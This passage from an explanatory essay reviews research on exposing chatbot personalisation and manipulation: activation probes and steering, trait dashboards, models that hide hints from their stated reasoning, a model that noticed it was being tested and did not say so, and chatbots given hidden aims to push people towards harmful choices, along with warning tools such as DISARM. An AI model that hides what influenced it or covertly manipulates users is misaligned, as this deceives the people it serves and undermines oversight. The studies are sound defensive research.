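If the shop has an interest in misleading B, B could get the explanation from a different source. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a limited version of this idea in *Exposing the Biased Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models in Explainable Recommender Systems*. They corrupted a shopping recommender so that it wrote unusually persuasive reasons for certain products. As a defence, they had a second model reword the requests sent to the recommender. This cut the number of shoppers who switched to the promoted product by 33% to 68%,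 whereas telling the recommender to avoid bias hardly helped. However, GPT-3.5 simulated the shoppers, and it is far from certain that people would behave the same way.

An independent explainer would also need information about the shop's aims and its estimate of B, which the shop doesn't want to share. B would also have to trust the explainer. In Danry and colleagues' study, the AI that gave participants wrong verdicts seemed to be a neutral judge of other people's headlines, which may be part of why they believed it.

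Masters and colleagues found that a simpler measure helped. They built another assistant that still recommended a route in its own interest, but gave no reasons and showed all the routes in a table, ranked by speed. It persuaded people to switch only 10.7% of the time. The table let drivers compare the routes themselves. A table works when the choice depends on one thing that everyone can see, such as journey time, but no table on B's screen would show what the shop had predicted about B.

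### Saying that an explanation is personalised

Participants in Yang and colleagues' study wanted to be told when an explanation had been tailored to them. The researchers told them only at the end, so the study does not show whether knowing would have changed their decisions. Knowing might have made little difference, since popups telling people that a political ad suited their personality barely changed how they rated the ad.

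*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) gives a reason to disclose more than the fact that an AI is personalised. In this study, an AI argued for a preset ranking of options in a financial decision, regardless of what the participant preferred. Fitting its arguments to participants' circumstances changed their decisions but did not correspondingly change how they rated the AI. Matching their conversational style had no significant effect.

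Some of those people may have changed their decisions for good reasons, since an argument about someone's own circumstances can be more relevant as well as more persuasive. But people could not learn what the personalisation was for from a label that disclosed only that the arguments were personalised. The paper recommends that the screen always show which outcome the AI is promoting, who chose it, which personal details the AI used, and which arguments depend on those details. For B, the screen might read: "This shop wants you to buy today. We mention low stock because you have bought in a hurry before."

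## Showing users what a chatbot has inferred about them

A screen can list the personal details an AI used only if somebody knows what they were. B's shop has its estimate on file, but a chatbot may never write down what it has inferred about a person. Its user model may exist only in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. If the person asks what it has inferred about them and how that affected its advice, the answer is more text from the same system, and researchers have good evidence that such text leaves things out.

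### What models leave out of their reasons

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers plant hints in questions to test whether these steps include what influenced the answer. In the version that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes, a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again, adding a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C was not its first answer. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

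*Lie to Me* (2026) reports tests that gave hints to reasoning models from several developers. Three of the models usually mentioned the hint in their thinking but hardly ever in their answers, so someone who read only the answers would rarely learn about it. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its thinking 93.0% of the time and never in its answers. The figures were 97.8% and 3.0% for Step-3.5-Flash, and 97.8% and 5.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures are rough because software produced them by searching for keywords, but the gap is very large.

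The models' reasoning acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that invited rule-breaking. This is worrying because a chatbot that adjusts its advice to what a user seems to want to hear is responding to something similar. The size of the difference is uncertain because two automatic methods of judging the reasoning disagreed. They put overall faithfulness at 69.7% and 82.6%, and differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that encouraged the model to agree with someone.

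*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that had no influence on it. Its experiments used small models that are not specialised for reasoning, but its point about the word "faithful" is fair. This doesn't help users much, because an explanation can be true and still leave out what they need to know, as "Because you viewed shoes" did for B.

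Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the work of a team at the AI company Anthropic that studies what happens inside neural networks. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both are reasons to look at the activations directly.

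### Finding the user model

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat window for ordinary users with a side panel that shows the chatbot's model of the user and lets the person change it. The researchers used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, because they needed access to its activations. They looked for four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

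They first needed conversations with people whose attributes they knew. No suitable collection existed, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write both sides of 13,900 conversations between a chatbot and a user with a given attribute. For example, they prompted for a conversation with a male user that would "reflect this user's gender". They then used GPT-4 to infer the attributes from the conversations. Its labels matched the intended ones 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it could not reliably infer education.

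Next, they trained linear probes to read the attributes from the activations. They ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last word. The probe calculates a probability from them:

p = σ(x · θ)

Here x is a list of 5,120 numbers from one layer of the network, and θ is a list of 5,120 learned weights. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into a probability, so that a total of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. Each category, such as older adults or children, has its own probe that separates its members from everyone else.

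| Attribute | Categories | Conversations | Accuracy of the best probes | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 4,000 | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | Male, female | 2,400 | 94% | 93% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college and beyond | 4,500 | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 3,000 | 97% | 97% |

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on conversations they had held back from training. The figures are high partly because language models wrote those conversations too, and a model told to write as a man is likely to make his gender rather obvious. The probes learned to recognise men and pensioners as language models portray them. The researchers originally included a non-binary category but dropped it, partly because the classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

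### Changing the user model

A probe can find information in a network that the network never uses. To test whether the user model affected the chatbot's answers, the researchers changed it and watched what happened. They added a control vector to the activations:

new activations = old activations + N × v

The vector v is the direction that represents an attribute, such as high socioeconomic status, and N sets how strongly the model is pushed in that direction. The researchers got v from a second set of probes, trained on the last word of the user's message. They set N to 8, applied the push in ten of the network's layers, and repeated it until the reply was complete.

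They wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and had the chatbot answer each twice. For gender, they pushed its user model towards "female" for one answer and "male" for the other. GPT-4 then had to work out which answer was which. It got between 93% and 100% right (last column of the table), compared with about half for guessing. The weights of the original probes are better at reading the user model but were worse at changing it, with success rates of 80% to 93%.

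One of the disturbing changes involved a question about how to get to Hawaii. The chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. It withheld an option by denying that it existed, whereas suggesting cheaper flights to somebody on a low income might be considerate. A traveller would have had no reason to suspect that the answer depended on who was asking.

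The example shows that LLaMa2Chat's factual claims, and not just its tone or suggestions, can depend on its user model. It doesn't establish that the model would give an actual poor traveller the same answer, because the researchers chose the strength of the push, and it may have been stronger than anything a real conversation would produce.

### What people did with the dashboard

TalkTuner's panel begins with every attribute marked "unknown". As the conversation continues, the panel shows the most likely category for each attribute and a confidence percentage. Users can click an arrow to pin a category at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then answers again.

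Nineteen people tried the panel. All had used chatbots before, and 16 were students or researchers. They asked the chatbot what to wear to a friend's birthday party, how to plan a trip and how to design an exercise routine. They used a plain chat window for one task, the panel without its controls for another, and the panel with its controls for the third.

After six turns of conversation, the panel was right about people's age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The researchers did not ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they could not check the accuracy of that reading, which influenced the Hawaii answer.

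A panel's description of a user can be a good explanation even when it is wrong about the person, because users need to know what the chatbot has inferred about them. Chen and colleagues saw several cases of this. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel incorrectly listed him as female, which explained the suggestions because the chatbot was treating him as a woman.

The controls revealed at least as much as the readings. The same man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then set his status to low, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. The researchers had not expected this. Three participants got more detailed answers after telling the chatbot they were male. Nearly half of all participants noticed some kind of bias.

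These people were running their own small experiment. B wanted to know why the banner appeared for B and not for A, but had to rely on the shop for an answer. Someone with TalkTuner can ask the same question as a different sort of person and compare the replies. The comparison is hard to fake with a well-chosen reason, and it takes seconds, which matters if people check things only when it takes little effort.

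Participants said the controls made them feel more in control, and they strongly wanted both the readings (6.11 out of 7) and the controls (6.00). Five felt uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred about them, and seven worried about their privacy. One woman who got better answers as a man said it made her sad, but she would "rather see it and be able to adjust it" than have the user model hidden.

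Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurate its inferences about them were. Trusting a chatbot for its accuracy makes sense when someone wants a suitable itinerary, but less sense as a defence against manipulation, because accurate inferences also make a chatbot better able to exploit people.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the dashboard protected anyone. The chatbot was not selling anything, and the study did not measure whether seeing the dashboard made people more or less likely to take its advice. The dashboard's four labels are also broad. For customer B, it might correctly show "adult, college-educated, middle income", which could describe customer A just as well. It would not show that B buys in a hurry, or that the shop wanted to use this.

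Researchers could run a more direct test by building a travel chatbot that recommends more expensive hotels to people it infers are rich. Half of these people would see the user model, and the researchers would compare the hotels the two groups choose. They could then explain the setup to all participants and ask who wanted to change their booking.

### Showing the chatbot's character instead

People might also protect themselves by watching how the chatbot behaves towards them. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) applied similar methods to the chatbot's own character. Eighty people wrote a system prompt (the instructions a chatbot follows throughout a conversation) for a companion that would offer emotional support. About half then saw a circular chart that showed how empathetic, honest, toxic or sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) the companion was likely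 to be, as predicted from the model's activations.

People's predictions about their chatbots were significantly off for 11 of the 15 characteristics that the researchers could analyse. They expected the chatbots to be more empathetic and honest, and less sycophantic, than the activations indicated.

People who saw the chart reported more trust in their chatbot after using it than those who didn't (5.60 versus 5.13 out of 7, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations). But they had started out slightly more trusting, and the two groups' trust changed by similar amounts during the study. The difference in trust after use was also the only significant result among ten comparisons of the questionnaire answers, so it may be due to chance.

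The chart changed little else. People who saw it revised their prompts about as often as people who didn't (they wrote 1.64 versions on average, against 1.58) and created chatbots with similar characters. They were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They still rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and wanted to use it again.

If the chart did raise trust, it is not clear that the trust was justified. The researchers checked the chart's readings by having another model write prompts that called for different levels of each trait. The readings accounted for only about a third of the variation in the tendency to make things up, and a little over half of the variation in sycophancy. Even so, one participant who had asked for truth and honesty made good use of the chart. It indicated that the chatbot would not prioritise those qualities, and the chatbot went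 on to give false information.

### Following the chatbot through a conversation

A chatbot's character can change during a conversation, but a chart based only on the system prompt cannot show this. The same researchers therefore built a version that updates after every message. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested it on 246 people, using the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*.

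They measured six traits: empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy, sophistication and roboticness. For each one they had the model answer 40 questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to show its opposite. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, v, that stands for the trait. The score for a new message is

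s = (a · v) / |v|²

where a is the list of activations at the end of the user's message, just before the model starts to reply. With only two numbers in each list, suppose a is (3, 1) and v is (2, 0). Then a · v is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, and |v|², the squared length of v, is 4. The score is 1.5, meaning that a reaches one and a half times as far in the trait's direction as v does. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, so that −1 on empathy, for instance, means as unempathetic as the model gets.

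Everyone had two ten-minute chats. Before each, they read the chatbot's system prompt and predicted its score on all six traits, and afterwards they rated how it had behaved. Nobody saw a chart in the first chat. In the second, a third of them saw a chart that stayed fixed, a third saw one that updated and flagged the biggest change after each message, and a third saw none. The researchers compared each person's ratings with the scores:

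error = √(average of (rating − score)² over the six traits)

Somebody whose ratings were all 0.5 away from the scores would have an error of 0.5. In the first chat, the average error was between 0.6 and 0.7, and talking to the chatbot didn't reduce it.

In the second chat, people with charts had a lower error than the other group, by 0.36 standard deviations when judging the chatbot's behaviour afterwards and by 0.49 when predicting it beforehand. People with the updating chart also did better than those with the fixed one, by 0.32 standard deviations, when judging the conversation as a whole. The benefits were greatest for a chatbot instructed to be bold and play any character, which people had found harder to judge.

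The improvement before the chat means little, because participants could see the chart while they made their predictions, and the researchers took the correct answers from the scores it showed. They describe that measure mainly as a check that people understood the chart. Judging a whole conversation afterwards took more thought, since people had to combine many readings, but the researchers still marked their answers against what the chart had shown them.

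One participant asked the chatbot for advice on making friends and on narrating audiobooks, ignored the updating chart, and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy after finding it "very kind and empathetic". The empathy score had been negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error by the participant, who trusted the text over the activations, but the score could equally be wrong.

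Other cases in the paper make the second possibility hard to dismiss. When another participant changed the subject to retirement accounts, the empathy score dropped from about zero to −0.65 and stayed low. The chatbot may have turned cold, and that participant did find it uncaring, but the score may also partly reflect the subject, since few people want sympathy when they ask about pensions. The researchers checked the scores against system prompts written to call for different levels of each trait, and the match was very close. They also had three people rate a sample of those prompts, but neither check had independent readers judge the chatbot's replies.

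The confidence result doesn't depend on the scores. People who never saw a chart finished the study more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, by 0.41 points on a 7-point scale, although their judgements had not improved. People who saw charts did not become more confident. Someone who knows they cannot predict a chatbot's behaviour well may be more careful with it.

The charts could also reveal half of a manipulative prediction. In Karny and colleagues' example, a user writes "I have been feeling lonely recently" and the romantic reading rises. The user could guess that the chatbot was responding to their loneliness, but would see only the response and not the inference. TalkTuner shows only the inference. A panel with both readings would come closer to an explanation, but users would still have to decide whether to end the conversation, and neither study tested what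 they would do.

### Inferences from people's own chats

The people in these studies talked to a chatbot for minutes, but many ChatGPT users have years of saved conversations. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular users to export their ChatGPT histories. A tool called the Reflective Layer then listed what a language model could infer from those histories and linked each inference to the messages behind it.

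In the researchers' example, a woman asks for help with a note to her manager requesting sick leave and adds that she can still send a client some work that evening. The tool infers that she "may feel work pressure while sick", with a confidence of 78% and a sensitivity of 84%. She hadn't said so, but the guess is reasonable, and a company selling stress remedies would pay for it.

Each participant rated about 12 inferences, for a total of 215. Participants chose half of these themselves, and the other half were the most sensitive of those remaining. They judged 77% of the inferences accurate. They were generally more curious than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

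Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. One participant exclaimed that it "knows" when she read that she might be socially isolated. She objected that she had not realised anyone could work this out from her chats. This supports one argument for explanations, that people are unaware of what a system can infer even when they typed all the evidence themselves.

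Some inferences were wrong in ways that only the user could spot. When one person pasted in a job advertisement, the tool treated details from it as facts about that person. It also treated another person's single request as a lasting habit. The links to the original messages made such mistakes easy to trace. In 15 cases, people did not want an inference displayed even though it was accurate. One of these inferences concerned legal records and gender identity.

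Participants also cared who would use an inference. They were fairly comfortable with the chatbot's provider using it to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5), but much less comfortable with advertisers using it to target them (2.58) or outside tools using it to act on their behalf (2.34). Several feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as health problems or worries about status. Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the provider but not the others. ChatGPT's advertisements blur that distinction because OpenAI, the provider, uses people's past chats to choose which advertisements they see.

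The Reflective Layer can't explain any particular reply or advertisement, because its inferences came from the researchers' own software, not from ChatGPT. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a commercial chatbot would make or use the same inferences. The tool therefore warns people only about what a company could infer. TalkTuner's readings come from the chatbot that is answering, but it gives users no evidence they could check. For example, a person who reads "lower socioeconomic status, 80%" can't see which of their messages produced that reading.

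### Turning activations into sentences

Probes can find only what researchers have thought to look for, so someone would have to train one for "buys in a hurry" before B could learn that a chatbot had inferred it. A newer method describes activations in ordinary sentences, without a list of labels chosen in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic trained two copies of a language model to do this. The first turns a set of activations into a short text, and the second reconstructs the activations from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original activations, so the text has to carry as much information about them as possible.

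The resulting texts can include traits of the user that the model could pick up from the conversation, such as gender or occupation. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the texts also showed that the model had sometimes recognised it was being tested but had not said so. Models' answers left out this same kind of information in the experiments with hints.

But training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithfulness. A fluent sentence could contain a detail that the network never represented, as long as the rest was good enough to rebuild the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts became more informative during training, and they confirmed their case studies with other methods, but an ordinary user could not run such checks. A plausible but false sentence about someone's envy or loneliness would also be harder to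 dismiss than a percentage, because people find written reasons convincing.

Anthropic has since used such tools as the basis of monitors that run while people use its models. Lindsey writes in an update that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement concerns specialists looking for misbehaviour by the model, who can investigate a doubtful reading. There is more reason for caution with a user who sees one sentence on a screen, because that user has less information for judging whether it is right.

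### Whether a provider would show the panel

All three interfaces that read activations used small open models. For ChatGPT or Claude, only the company that runs the model can read its activations, so users who want to know what the chatbot has inferred about them depend on a company that may profit from the inference. Probes also have to be built for each model. A company that updates its chatbot would need to check that the old probes still work, and it might be reluctant to publish a reading that made the new version look sycophantic.

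Companies have been reluctant to disclose even their system prompts, which are much easier to explain than a chatbot's inferences about a user. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, note that most providers keep these prompts secret and instruct their models not to reveal them. The 109 users they surveyed overwhelmingly wanted more openness. Providers have some good reasons for secrecy, such as making safety rules harder to get round, but some have begun to publish their prompts, occasionally after public pressure.

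The system prompt may be the more useful disclosure for someone worried about manipulation. A shop that wanted its chatbot to mention low stock to hesitant customers could put that instruction in the prompt in plain English. B could then learn the shop's aim from the prompt, but not from the user model. Showing both would work best, since B could see from the prompt how the chatbot treats hesitant customers and from the panel whether it had classed B as hesitant.

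A live panel would put labels such as "lower socioeconomic status" on a screen that a colleague or partner might see. One TalkTuner user said that a poor person might feel a little uncomfortable having to select "low" by hand if the chatbot got it wrong. The provider also has to extract a label from the activations to display it, and could then store the label or use it to sell advertising. A company could misuse the control vector too, by making its chatbot treat every customer as rich.

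European law might not help users see these inferences. The Court of Justice has confirmed that people can obtain the profiles a company generates about them, but that right is most useful when the company has a profile on file. If a chatbot's model of the user exists only while the chatbot computes its reply, the provider has no such record unless it chooses to read that model.

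## Exposing a chatbot's manipulation during the conversation

Nobody was trying to manipulate the people who tested TalkTuner. Other researchers have given chatbots a harmful aim, told them to hide it, and measured the effect on people who asked the chatbots for advice. One team also showed people the aim during the conversation.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine making a decision. Some were choosing products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others were deciding how to handle an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful product, for example, was cheap at first but had a subscription that would eventually take the buyer over budget. People rated the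 options before and after talking to an AI assistant for at least ten turns.

The assistant had three versions, all running on GPT-4o. The first was meant to help. The second had a hidden aim of steering people towards one of the harmful options, and under its instructions, it would earn 100 points for succeeding and none if the person picked the good option. The third had the same aim and points, plus a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

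| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option (products) | Switched to a harmful option (emotional problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% or 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% or 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of techniques | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper gives two different figures for some of the product decisions, but the gap is large either way. The list of techniques made almost no difference, so a company would need no expertise in psychology to manipulate people this way. Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. Without being asked directly about ulterior motives, 13% to 29% of those choosing products with a manipulative assistant mentioned signs of them, as did 8% to 10% of those with emotional problems.

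This was a fairly pure case of manipulative prediction, because the manipulative assistants were given each person's scores on a short personality test and told to consider the weaknesses associated with them. But Sabour and colleagues gave the scores to every assistant, so the experiment cannot show how much the scores contributed. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money.

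In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied questions closer to everyday life, such as whether to start investing. They listed 17 manipulative tactics, which work through emotion (flattery, guilt), attention (scarcity, defaults) or social pressure (appeals to authority, "everyone is doing this"), and five hidden incentives that a chatbot might serve, such as selling things or making people dependent on it. Before and after talking to a chatbot, 1,035 people rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100. People whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the belief it was promoting.

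### Whether hiding the aim makes it stronger

In both of these studies, people had a full conversation about what the chatbot was meant to influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built a general-purpose assistant, and 3,160 American voters used it for a month before the experiment started. For the next eight weeks, the assistant argued against some people's opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant for those eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

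The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, though a finer scale of opinion showed a slight effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The covert assistant rarely had the chance to say much about basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it do so. When it did, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But people whose habits gave it more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than the others.

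The covert and open conversations differed in length and subject as well as in openness, so comparing them doesn't show that hiding an aim makes no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, kept the chatbot the same and changed only what people knew about it. It argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign, with instructions to use facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The study divided 1,500 participants in the UK into three groups. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group that got no disclosure, and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated. It moved opinions by 6.3 points in the group that saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal.

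Hiding the aim therefore roughly doubled the effect of the same chatbot. The AI label had no effect, presumably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. This is a problem for the AI Act, because Article 50 requires chatbot providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not what the chatbot is trying to get them to do.

Hiding manipulation can also make it less effective. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, about 2,000 people chose an e-book to receive, and the researchers randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% of people picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote those books. When the researchers also told the chatbot to be subtle so that nobody would notice, the figure fell to 40.7%. People resist less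 when they don't know a chatbot's aim, but a chatbot that must avoid suspicion can't push as hard or as often.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum object to hidden influence whether or not it is strong. On their account, the covert assistant was manipulating people even when it failed to sway them, while the 21-point shift may have been honest persuasion. But in these experiments, protection is most urgent when a person has a long conversation about a decision they brought to the chatbot, and the chatbot has an aim they don't know about.

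### How DISARM works

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built DISARM, an interface on top of a chat window that shows people which tactics the chatbot is using and what goal they may serve.

The researchers first tried a prototype on 12 people. A panel beside the chat listed every tactic the chatbot had used so far, but people hardly looked at it because there was too much to read. They preferred short tags attached to the messages. The chatbot was also so blatant that people recognised the manipulation without help and had little reason to open the explanations, so the researchers made the manipulation subtler.

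In the main experiment, 488 Americans each rated eight statements, such as "Companies generally act in users' best interests" and "Overworking can lead to better outcomes". They then picked one of the topics where their belief and confidence were lowest, and discussed it with a chatbot for seven to ten messages. The chatbot was instructed to move them towards agreeing with the statement to serve a harmful incentive, without revealing that it had one. Before each reply, it wrote a plan that named at most one tactic and one incentive.

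For 238 of the participants, DISARM displayed information from those plans.

- After the chatbot's third reply, a compulsory notice said that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the type of pressure in its latest message (emotional, cognitive or social). A short tutorial followed.
- From then on, a small tag appeared under every reply that used a tactic.
- Anyone who opened a tagged reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might be working on them, and the incentive it might serve.
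- A summary, modelled on a nutrition label, gave the share of replies that used a tactic and described the incentives behind them. It ended with what a healthier assistant would have done.

Suppose someone asks whether companies can be trusted with their data, and the chatbot replies that leading researchers consider sharing it perfectly safe. DISARM would tag the reply "social", highlight "leading researchers", and call it an appeal to authority. It would also add that the reply may be meant to get the person to give away more data. The shop gave B no explanation of this kind.

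### What people did with the warnings

Smith and colleagues measured change in belief by subtracting each person's first rating from their last. People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, and people with it moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. After adjusting for differences among the eight topics, the researchers estimated that DISARM reduced the movement by 12.1 points, with a margin of error of about four points. The last column of the table gives each difference in standard deviations.

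| Measure | Without DISARM | With DISARM | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the chatbot's aim (out of 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 | 0.50 |
| Rise in confidence (out of 100) | 11.2 | 10.7 | 0.02 |
| Trust in the chatbot's intentions (out of 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 | 0.84 |
| Chatbot is ethical (out of 7) | 4.59 | 2.81 | 0.85 |
| Plan to act on some of its advice (out of 7) | 4.24 | 3.23 | 0.52 |

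This is by far the strongest evidence in any of the cases that an explanation can protect people from manipulation. Still, the warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot more than their intention to follow its advice. Both groups also finished about 11 points more confident in their beliefs, even though one group had seen repeated warnings during the half-hour study that the chatbot was manipulative.

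Although the average change among people with DISARM was small, many of their beliefs moved a long way, some towards the statement and some away from it (the standard deviation was 22.6 points). Some of the statements were reasonable, such as "Paid services can be effective for meeting people", which is probably true. A person who rejects a reasonable idea because a manipulative chatbot suggested it has not judged it on its merits. The experiment shows that DISARM countered the chatbot's influence, but it could not show that people ended up with better beliefs, because the statements had no agreed right answers.

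Participants may also have given the ratings they thought the researchers wanted. Those ratings would have been easy to guess for someone who had read several times that the chatbot was pushing them towards a belief.

People with DISARM sent 1,927 messages. They carried on with the conversation in 40.5% of them, disputed the substance of the advice in 28.4%, and confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6%. One person who confronted it wrote, "I need objective advice, not flattery".

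The 40.5% figure probably overstates how passive people were. It appears to cover whole conversations, which averaged about eight messages, and people sent roughly the first three before the notice appeared. The category also includes curt refusals such as "just declining". People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, but that may be because they found its advice more convincing to begin with.

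### How much the explanations contributed

DISARM combines a compulsory warning with explanations, and nobody in the experiment got the warning alone. The warning might have produced most of the effect by itself.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot that would argue against their political views, some people read a short paragraph explaining that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present one side of an issue. They weren't told whether this chatbot would do so. The paragraph alone cut the change in people's opinions by about 46%. In the second experiment, also telling some people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference.

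The gap between 46% and 78% doesn't measure how much DISARM's explanations contributed, because the experiments used different chatbots, topics and measures. DISARM's true effect could also plausibly be as low as half, which is within the margin of error for the general paragraph. So its tags, highlighting and summary may have helped a great deal or hardly at all.

The result seems to conflict with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that telling people about the chatbot's aim mattered. But they compared that disclosure with a label that mentioned only AI, whereas the general paragraph already raises the possibility of manipulation. Both results would make sense if people mainly need a reason to suspect that a chatbot is trying to change their minds, since they can then usually work out the direction from what it says.

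Smith and colleagues propose testing DISARM's parts separately. A group that sees tags on randomly chosen replies would be worth adding. These tags would be like the empty "placebic" explanations that earned as much trust as real ones. If random tags protected people just as well, the protection would come from suspicion rather than from the content of the explanations.

### Detecting manipulation without the plan

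DISARM's tags were accurate because they came from the chatbot's own plan. A company that wanted to manipulate its customers would be unlikely to share such a plan, and a chatbot that had learned to manipulate during training might not write one. A protective tool would therefore usually have to work from the text of the conversation.

The researchers tried this and gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand, and a language model labelled the same replies. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

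κ = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 70% of replies and would have agreed on 50% by guessing, kappa is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. The two researchers' kappa with each other ranged from 0.352 to 0.486. The language model's kappa with them ranged from 0.010 to 0.106, barely better than guessing.

A better model might identify the tactics more accurately, but it is hard to train or test one when people disagree about which tactic is being used. In Shen and colleagues' study, two trained annotators chose the same tactic for only 55% of the chatbot's turns. "Leading researchers consider this safe" is an appeal to authority, but an honest adviser would also say it if it were true. It is manipulative because of the speaker's aim, which can't be seen in the sentence itself.

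Even a perfect detector of manipulative tactics might not measure how dangerous a chatbot is. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. How often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed what people believed or did. Shen and colleagues likewise found almost no relationship between existing manipulation detectors' verdicts and how far people's beliefs moved. DISARM's summary opens with the share of replies that used a tactic, and people could easily mistake a low share for safety.

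Language models were better at directly estimating how much a conversation changed a person's belief. GPT-4o's forecasts, based on the transcript and the person's first rating, had a correlation of 0.46 with the real changes, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Adding information about the person's personality and background did not improve the forecasts. A monitor could use such forecasts to decide when to step in, though they could also help a manipulator pick the most effective reply.

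Velez and colleagues suggest looking for manipulation across many conversations instead of within one. An outside auditor could send a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers start to lean in one direction. The auditor would not have to decide whether any single sentence is manipulative, but would miss steering that depends on who is asking unless they posed as many different people. Linear probes might also help if they could detect a hidden aim in a chatbot's activations, but only a company with access to the model could run them.

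### False alarms

Every chatbot in the DISARM experiment was manipulative, so a warning was always justified. Most real replies presumably are not manipulative, so even a detector that is usually right could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 in 100 replies is manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 replies, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so about 85% of its warnings would be wrong.

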